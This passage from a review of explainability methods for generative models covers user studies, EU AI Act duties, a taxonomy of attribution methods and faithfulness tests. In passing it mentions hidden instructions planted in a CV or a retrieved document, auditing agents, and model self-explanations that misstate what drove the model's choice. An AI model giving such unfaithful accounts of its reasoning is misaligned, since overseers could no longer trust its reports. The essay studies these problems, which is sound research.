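Eight experienced users of generative AI then tried the features while thinking aloud, in sessions of about 45 minutes. They wanted clickable sources and liked seeing the steps, though they found the steps vague. They complained that there was too much text, and some wanted explanations of the explanations. The researchers conclude that most features should appear only when users ask for them. None of the eight worked in customer service, and the study didn't measure whether any feature improved decisions, so it is better evidence of what irritates users than of how the features affect their reliance on the AI.

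The confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, is based on how closely the retrieved pages match the question in vector similarity. A history page that gives the wrong year could match a question about the bridge perfectly, but a reader will naturally take a score of 0.95 to mean a 95% chance that the answer is right. Participants noticed that the score was always high, and some feared it would lead to blind trust.

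Participants also suspected that the original answer was wrong when examples of how it would change differed from it, and trusted it more when the examples matched. This rule can mislead them, because instructions for a different phone should differ, so a good example of this kind would lead participants to doubt a correct answer.

### Readers of explanations for pictures

Experiments on image generators have mostly addressed other questions. *Explainable Generative AI* describes a study by Di Lodovico and colleagues of how people account for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with heat maps among the explanations. Participants formed varied theories about how the generator worked and kept revising them. The review classes this evidence as anecdotal. It also covers a study by Katsuragi and Tanaka, in which written explanations from a generative model increased designers' trust in its suggestions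 for T-shirt layouts, though greater trust doesn't show that the designs improved.

Kim and colleagues' measure won't transfer directly to pictures, because a picture of a red car has no correct answer to agree with. A comparable experiment could give illustrators a picture with a known fault, such as pink snow, and count how many attempts they need to remove it. One group would see the correct heat map for each word, a second would see maps for other words, and a third would see no maps. If the first two groups did equally well, and better than the third, the maps would be helping by encouraging the illustrators rather than by informing them.

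### Which readers researchers serve and test

Such experiments are rare, judging by the same review. Its taxonomy has five audiences: developers, end users, domain experts, learners and educators, and policymakers and regulators. The review gives three examples for policymakers and regulators. Two are systems that keep tamper-resistant records of AI-assisted legal decisions, and both are on its list of techniques that nobody evaluated. The third concerns automated financial advice, and the review reports a measure of how readable its explanations are, though a regulator would presumably care more about whether they are true.

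Of the 45 primary studies, the review lists 14 that relied at least partly on anecdotal evidence and nine that asked experts to check the explanations. It calls surveys of users rare and cites a single example. It also credits only two studies with explicitly connecting their measurements to how people interpret explanations in practice. (A study can appear in more than one of these groups.)

This makes one of the review's more positive findings hard to accept. The review cites ten studies that it says "consistently report" gains in trust, satisfaction or performance. But it also lists two of them, including one on robot teaching assistants, as unevaluated, and four others as having anecdotal evidence, so the count of ten overstates what the field has tested on readers. Some results in the list are more promising, such as the finding by Leimeister and colleagues that factual explanations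 and analogies can help people detect a chatbot's fabrications.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives some readers a legal right to information. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts Langer and colleagues' five classes of people and argues that only methods designed for human understanding can connect their needs with the Act. That seems too narrow, because a technical test that laypeople can't follow may still support the documents a regulator reads.

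A duty to explain requires an answer to a "why" question about an output or a decision, while a duty to disclose requires a statement of fact, such as that a machine made a picture. In the Act, a provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work.

| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers | A system whose output deployers can interpret, with instructions for use | Mainly disclosure, with some support for explanation |
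| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems | People who use the system or see its output | Notice that they are dealing with AI, machine-readable marks on generated content, labels on deepfakes | Disclosure |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Authorities, developers who build on the model, the public | Technical documentation, and a public summary of the training content | Disclosure |
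| 86 | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | People whom a decision significantly affects | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | Explanation |

High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 applies only where a high-risk system is involved, so in practice it probably won't take effect before 2 December 2027. Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50.

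Neither running example would normally trigger a duty to explain. The provider of the image generator has to mark the image of the red car as artificial, but the mark doesn't show why the car is a hatchback. A summary of the chatbot's training content might mention encyclopedias and news sites without identifying the pages from which it learned the year.

Article 86 would matter if an employer rejected an applicant based on a language model's assessment. The applicant could ask what role the model played and what the decision was mainly based on. The article doesn't require the employer to trace the model's computation, but an honest answer might still require testing what influenced the assessment, because the model's own explanation could omit the applicant's age or an instruction hidden in the CV. An employer using a closed model may have access only to the text it produces.

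### AI systems as readers

Some explanations now go to a language model before any person sees them. Autoencoders can produce millions of features, far too many for people to name by hand. Automated labelling usually works like this:

1. A program collects passages on which a feature is strongly active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a label, such as "a year comes next".
3. A model that sees only the label predicts where the feature will be active in new passages.
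4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The passages are an explanation in the form of examples. Their audience is the labelling model, which turns them into text for a second audience, the researcher. The last two steps test whether the label predicts the feature's activity, which is a better check than whether it sounds right. They don't test whether the feature affects the output or whether the model would use the same unit. The partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues scored almost as well on automated interpretability as trained ones, so a model can find good labels for features that training barely shaped.

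Auditing agents use explanations to complete a task, and the results have been mixed. Tools that read a model's internals helped Anthropic's agents in 2025, but the *AuditBench* investigator in 2026 gained little from tools that used activations, and did worse with one of them than with chat alone. The investigator may have wasted effort on uninformative results, similar to how readers in Reinhard and colleagues' study lost patience with extra text, but the success rates alone aren't enough to establish this.

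The form of an explanation may also matter to these readers. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, which a language model can use without learning to interpret lists of features. But these autoencoders are copies of the model under audit, so agents that use them could succeed more because of what the copies already contain than because of the sentences. Giving agents the same activations once as sentences and once as scored features would help separate these two causes. Another group of agents could receive sentences taken from a different model's activations, which would show whether agents were using the explanations or only searching longer because they had them.

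## Existing methods placed on all the dimensions

The table below places sixteen methods on all seven dimensions. The first eight explain text, the last seven explain images, and SMILE works for both. Each row describes one typical use of a method. "Prompt" includes supplied documents and earlier messages, and "developers" includes researchers. A dagger (†) marks a cell with two values.

| Method | Timing | Target | Source | Explainer | Access | Audience | Form |
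|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | After | One feature | Prompt | Outside | Probabilities | Users, developers† | Scores |
| Chain-of-thought | During | Whole output | Prompt | Generator | Text | Users, monitoring programs† | Text |
| Reason given after the answer | After | One feature | Prompt | Generator | Text | Users | Dialogue |
| Influence functions | After | Whole output | Training data | Outside | Weights (with data) | Developers | Scores, examples† |
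| OLMoTrace | After | Whole output | Training data | Outside | Text (with data) | Users | Examples |
| Attribution graphs | After | One feature | Prompt, internals† | Outside | Weights | Developers | Scores |
| Steerling-8B's concepts | Built in | One feature | Internals | Outside | Weights | Developers | Scores |
| Failure attribution for agents | After | Whole conversation | Prompt | Outside | Text | Developers | Text |
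| SMILE | After | Whole output | Prompt | Outside | Text | Users | Scores, heat map† |
| DAAM | After | Whole output | Prompt | Outside | Weights | Users, developers† | Heat map |
| ConceptAttention | After | Whole output | Internals | Outside | Weights | Developers | Heat map |
| Unlearning the generated picture | After | Whole output | Training data | Outside | Weights (with data) | Developers | Scores, examples† |
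| Diffusion Lens | After | General behaviour | Internals | Outside | Weights | Developers | Examples |
| Autoencoders at three denoising stages | After | General behaviour | Internals | Outside | Weights | Developers | Heat map, text† |
| DifFRACT graphs | After | One feature | Prompt, internals† | Outside | Weights | Developers | Scores |
| B-cos diffusion | Built in | Whole output | Prompt | Outside | Weights | Developers | Scores, heat map† |

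All ten marked cells are in the source, audience or form columns, where the classification allows several values. The audience column lists only the intended readers, because few of these methods have been tested with the people they are meant for.

### Two rows in detail

Suppose a travel editor wants to know why the chatbot gave the year 1932. ContextCite runs the chatbot again on shortened versions of the two documents, so the explanation comes after generation. It measures only the probability of the year, so the target is one feature. The scores divide credit among parts of the documents, so the documents are the source. A separate program chooses the deletions and fits the scores, so the explainer is an outside method, and it needs output probabilities. The explanation has two audiences, because the scores of 4.0 for document A and 0.2 for document B may help the editor check the year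 or help a developer look for a hidden instruction.

Suppose an illustrator asks why the snow beside the red car in a generated picture is pink. DAAM draws a heat map for "red" from attention weights, so it needs access to the generator's internals. Its source is still the prompt, because the explanation is a word in the prompt. The map covers every position in the picture, so the target is the whole picture, even if the illustrator looks only at the pink patch. The map also can't separate the patch's colour from its shape. To check the explanation, the illustrator could replace "red" with "blue", keep the same starting noise, and see whether the tint changes.

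DAAM's timing is "after", as with other explanations that people assemble later from saved attention weights. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a tool that uses DAAM maps saved at each denoising step, but its timing is still "after" because people use the saved maps later to see how the map for each word changed, or where two words competed for the same part of the picture.

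### Where the definitions need repair

OLMoTrace doesn't fit the access dimension well. It searches the training data for words in the response and never uses the weights, but the dimension includes training data only as an addition to weights. It would be better to record access to the training data as a separate yes-or-no property.

The middle access value also needs a wider definition, because diffusion models have no token probabilities. Prakash and colleagues mention a method by Kong and colleagues (2023) that locates a word's effect in a picture using only the denoising network's outputs. This method requires access to more than the finished picture, but not to the weights. Defining the middle value as "output probabilities or noise estimates" would cover both kinds of generator.

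The two built-in methods, Steerling-8B and B-cos diffusion, are hard to place on the explainer dimension. Steerling-8B computes its concept contributions while it writes, but a separate program has to extract and list them. Both methods count as explained by an outside method because the rule requires the generator to write the explanation itself. A looser rule could also be reasonable, but the explainer value would then mostly repeat the timing value for such methods.

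With these repairs, the table distinguishes the methods fairly well. Only two pairs have identical rows: influence functions and unlearning, and attribution graphs and DifFRACT. Each pair has a text method and an image method with similar claims. The dimensions also apply when the type of output changes. Dehghani used SMILE on both language models and image editors, and only the output being explained changed. *I2AM* (2024) extends attention maps to generators that turn one image into another. A supplied image takes the place of the supplied documents, and no new value is needed.

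### How many combinations are in use

Without audience and form, the dimensions allow 3 timings × 4 targets × 3 sources × 2 explainers × 3 access levels = 216 combinations, not counting access to the training data. A method with two sources fills two combinations, so the sixteen methods could fill at most 18. They fill 14, or about 6% of the total. Most of the other combinations are empty because the list of methods is short.

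If the values had to be mutually exclusive, every possible set of sources would need its own value. Three sources can form seven sets, which would raise the total to 504 combinations, and the methods fill 13 of them.

To see whether one dimension predicts another, one can count the methods for each source and access level, counting those with two sources twice.

| Source | Text | Probabilities | Weights |
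|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Training data | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Internal computation | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every method that looks for reasons inside the model needs the weights, but some methods that need the weights, such as DAAM, look for reasons elsewhere. A guess of "weights" for all 18 entries would be right 12 times. Knowing each method's source would make the guess certain for methods that look inside the model, but it wouldn't improve the score, because the prompt methods divide evenly between text and weights.

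The explainer dimension also predicts access, but only because the definitions count every self-explanation as text-only. Timing is hard to test because 13 of the 16 methods work after generation. The 16 methods are chosen examples rather than a random sample, so the counts can't show how common each combination is in research.

Form is the dimension that varies most freely. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to explain a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence, in three forms: naming the most influential word, repeating the sentence with that word blacked out, or replacing the word with one that suits the second most likely label. Only the form changed, while the explainer and the source stayed the same. The experiment dealt with classification, but the three forms aren't specific to it.

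### Impossible and untried combinations

The definitions rule out 96 of the 216 combinations. Self-explanations count as text-only, so the generator can't be the explainer at either of the other access levels, which removes 72. An outside method can't look for reasons in the internal computation without access to it, which removes another 24. Ten more make little sense because they would explain general behaviour "during generation", and general behaviour has no single output that an explanation could precede. Of the remaining 110, 14 are in use and 96 are possible but don't appear in the table.

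Some of these combinations have been tried. The table contains no outside method that works during generation, but *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes one. While a model reasons about a supplied picture, the method estimates which parts of the picture matter. It applies a linear formula to attention features the model has already stored, so it adds almost no running time. Chatbot citations are an example of another combination (during generation, one feature, prompt, generator, text). Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one is a text-only explanation that refers to the model's internal computation, although it was wrong.

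None of the methods described so far traces a whole conversation to the training data. A researcher could add up the log-probabilities of all the messages in an agent's failed run and calculate influence scores for the total. But if the decisive mistake is in one message among a hundred, its effect could disappear in the sum.

A generator could also have a built-in explanation that it writes itself, if its answer could depend only on reasons it had already put into words. Schneider describes a system by Creswell and Shanahan (2022) in which one language model selects information and another draws an inference. The system would come close to having such an explanation if the second model received only the selection.

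None of the table's methods for explaining image generators uses the generator itself as the explainer. A diffusion model that outputs only images can't fill that role, but a hybrid model that writes text before generating an image could.

### Speith's test on schemes for generators

Speith showed that older taxonomies put the same method under different headings. The same happens in three schemes made for generators or language models.

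| Method | Schneider | Palikhe and colleagues, June 2025 | *Explainable Generative AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Source: prompts, partly training data | External access, local, prompt time | Both pre-existing and modified |
| Retrieval | Source: prompts, partly training data | No entry | Pre-existing |
| SHAP | Feature attribution, source mainly the model | Feature attribution, external access, post hoc | Both pre-existing and modified |
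| Attention | Feature attribution, source mainly the model | Separate type, internal access, post hoc | Both pre-existing and modified |

The schemes classify chain-of-thought in mostly consistent ways. Schneider's "prompts" refers to what users can change to obtain an explanation, while "prompt time" refers to when the explanation arises. The two values in *Explainable Generative AI* depend on whether a study adapted the technique, so they describe the studies more than the method. The same review lists language models' self-explanations as a novel technique, although chain-of-thought is one kind of self-explanation.

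Schneider counts retrieval as an explanation method because answers based on a few supplied documents are easier to verify. The large table above has no row for retrieval because retrieval only gives the chatbot document A and doesn't show whether the year came from that document. ContextCite has a row because it can explain an answer based on retrieved documents.

Sources disagree more seriously about SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Schneider says most feature attribution needs white-box access, while Palikhe and colleagues mark their SHAP entries as external. Either can be right, because some versions of SHAP need only the model's outputs and others use gradients. But two of the entries marked external appear to be mislabelled. One is a version for program-writing models that the survey's own text describes as gradient-based, and the other is a study of how models use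 examples in a prompt, which also relies on gradients. *Explainable Generative AI* lists SHAP under feature attribution and, when a study combines it with a simpler stand-in model, under surrogate modelling as well. Speith found the same overlap for LIME.

Schneider classifies the source of an attention explanation as the model because the numbers come from inside it, whereas in the seven-dimension scheme the source of a map over words is the prompt. Both schemes describe the same computation but define "source" differently.

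In the longer September 2025 version of their survey, Palikhe and colleagues drop the access column and reclassify as global two methods they had earlier called local. One is ACDC, which prunes a network to find the part responsible for a task, and the other switches off attention heads to study how a model writes summaries. Researchers run both methods on individual inputs but use them to draw conclusions about a task, which may explain the change. Under the rule that each use gets its own entry, explaining one summary and explaining how a model summarises in general would be separate entries with different targets.

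*Explainable Generative AI* also separates techniques that work for AI in general from those that work only for generators. It reports 43 general techniques (53.3%) and 28 specific to generators (46.7%), but those counts give 60.6% and 39.4%. The printed percentages would fit 24 and 21 of the review's 45 studies. According to a figure caption, the figure's numbers in parentheses count techniques, so the reviewers probably based the percentages on studies and the counts on techniques. In that case, about six in ten techniques are general. The 43 could also be a misprint for 32, since 32 and 28 would give the printed percentages.

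### Does a method's place predict its faithfulness?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that programs that only compare a finished answer with its sources can't assess faithfulness, because they have no access to the model's internal process. But a user with text-only access can change the year in document A and run the chatbot again, so the ability to intervene seems to matter more here than access to that process.

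More access to a model doesn't guarantee a more faithful explanation. In two comparisons on generated outputs described earlier, ContextCite generally matched or beat attention and gradient methods, and a search for similar-looking training photographs beat the gradient method TRAK.

Methods in the same place can also differ greatly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed AT2, which gives each attention head its own weight:

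score(s) = Σ θ_h · A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to part s of the text. The method learns the weights θ_h from the effects of deleting random parts of the text in a set of training examples. Suppose one head gives document A 0.6 and document B 0.1, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.40 to 0.35. If the first head is a much better guide to the effects of deletion, AT2 might learn weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are then 0.55 for A and 0.16 for B.

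On generated answers, AT2 performed about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new example, even where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. AT2 can also trace an answer to the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. AT2 and averaged attention have the same source, timing, explainer and access, so none of these dimensions can explain their difference in accuracy.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) found a similar difference for generated reasoning. It extended five attribution methods with a graph that traces influence through the sentences the model had already written. On two sets of questions, the graph versions did better in all 40 deletion tests, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared gradient, attention and decomposition methods by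 removing single words from prompts and measuring the effect on the correct next token, so it did not test explanations of longer text. Integrated gradients beat a simpler gradient method in all three sets of results, once by 61.6 to 29.2.

Other comparisons involve classification. In Kancharla's comparison on sentiment labels, for example, SHAP's scores varied between runs. Findings about a single label may not apply to a long answer.

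The tests can also favour some methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the test keeps an average of 1.6 words for the first method and 1.1 for the second. The first can then look more faithful merely because the model receives more of the text.

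Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words. In the example, squaring the first method's scores makes them equal to the second's. Huang and Chan then compared attention, gradient and perturbation methods on both classification and open-ended generation. Their method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those words.

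Comparing self-explanations with outside methods is harder. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests that alter the input don't suit self-explanations, partly because both the answer and the explanation can change between runs. It recommends that evaluators account for this variation instead of relying on single runs. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) cites earlier work in which the faithfulness of self-explanations depended heavily on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

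*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by testing whether a self-explanation helps a second model predict what the first will do on a related question. The main measure is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 / 30, or about 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour. The conclusions were the same when the second model saw the reasoning written before the answer instead of the explanation shown to users, so on this test, timing did not affect whether the explanations helped. Some explanations were still highly misleading. In one case, after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, a model's explanation no longer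 matched its choice about whether a car should swerve.

The same design could compare self-explanations and outside methods on one scale. One predictor would see the chatbot's reason for "1932", another would see ContextCite's scores, and a third would see neither. All three would predict how the chatbot would answer if document A changed. For pictures, predictors could see a DAAM map or a list of influential photographs and predict how the car would look if the prompt changed.
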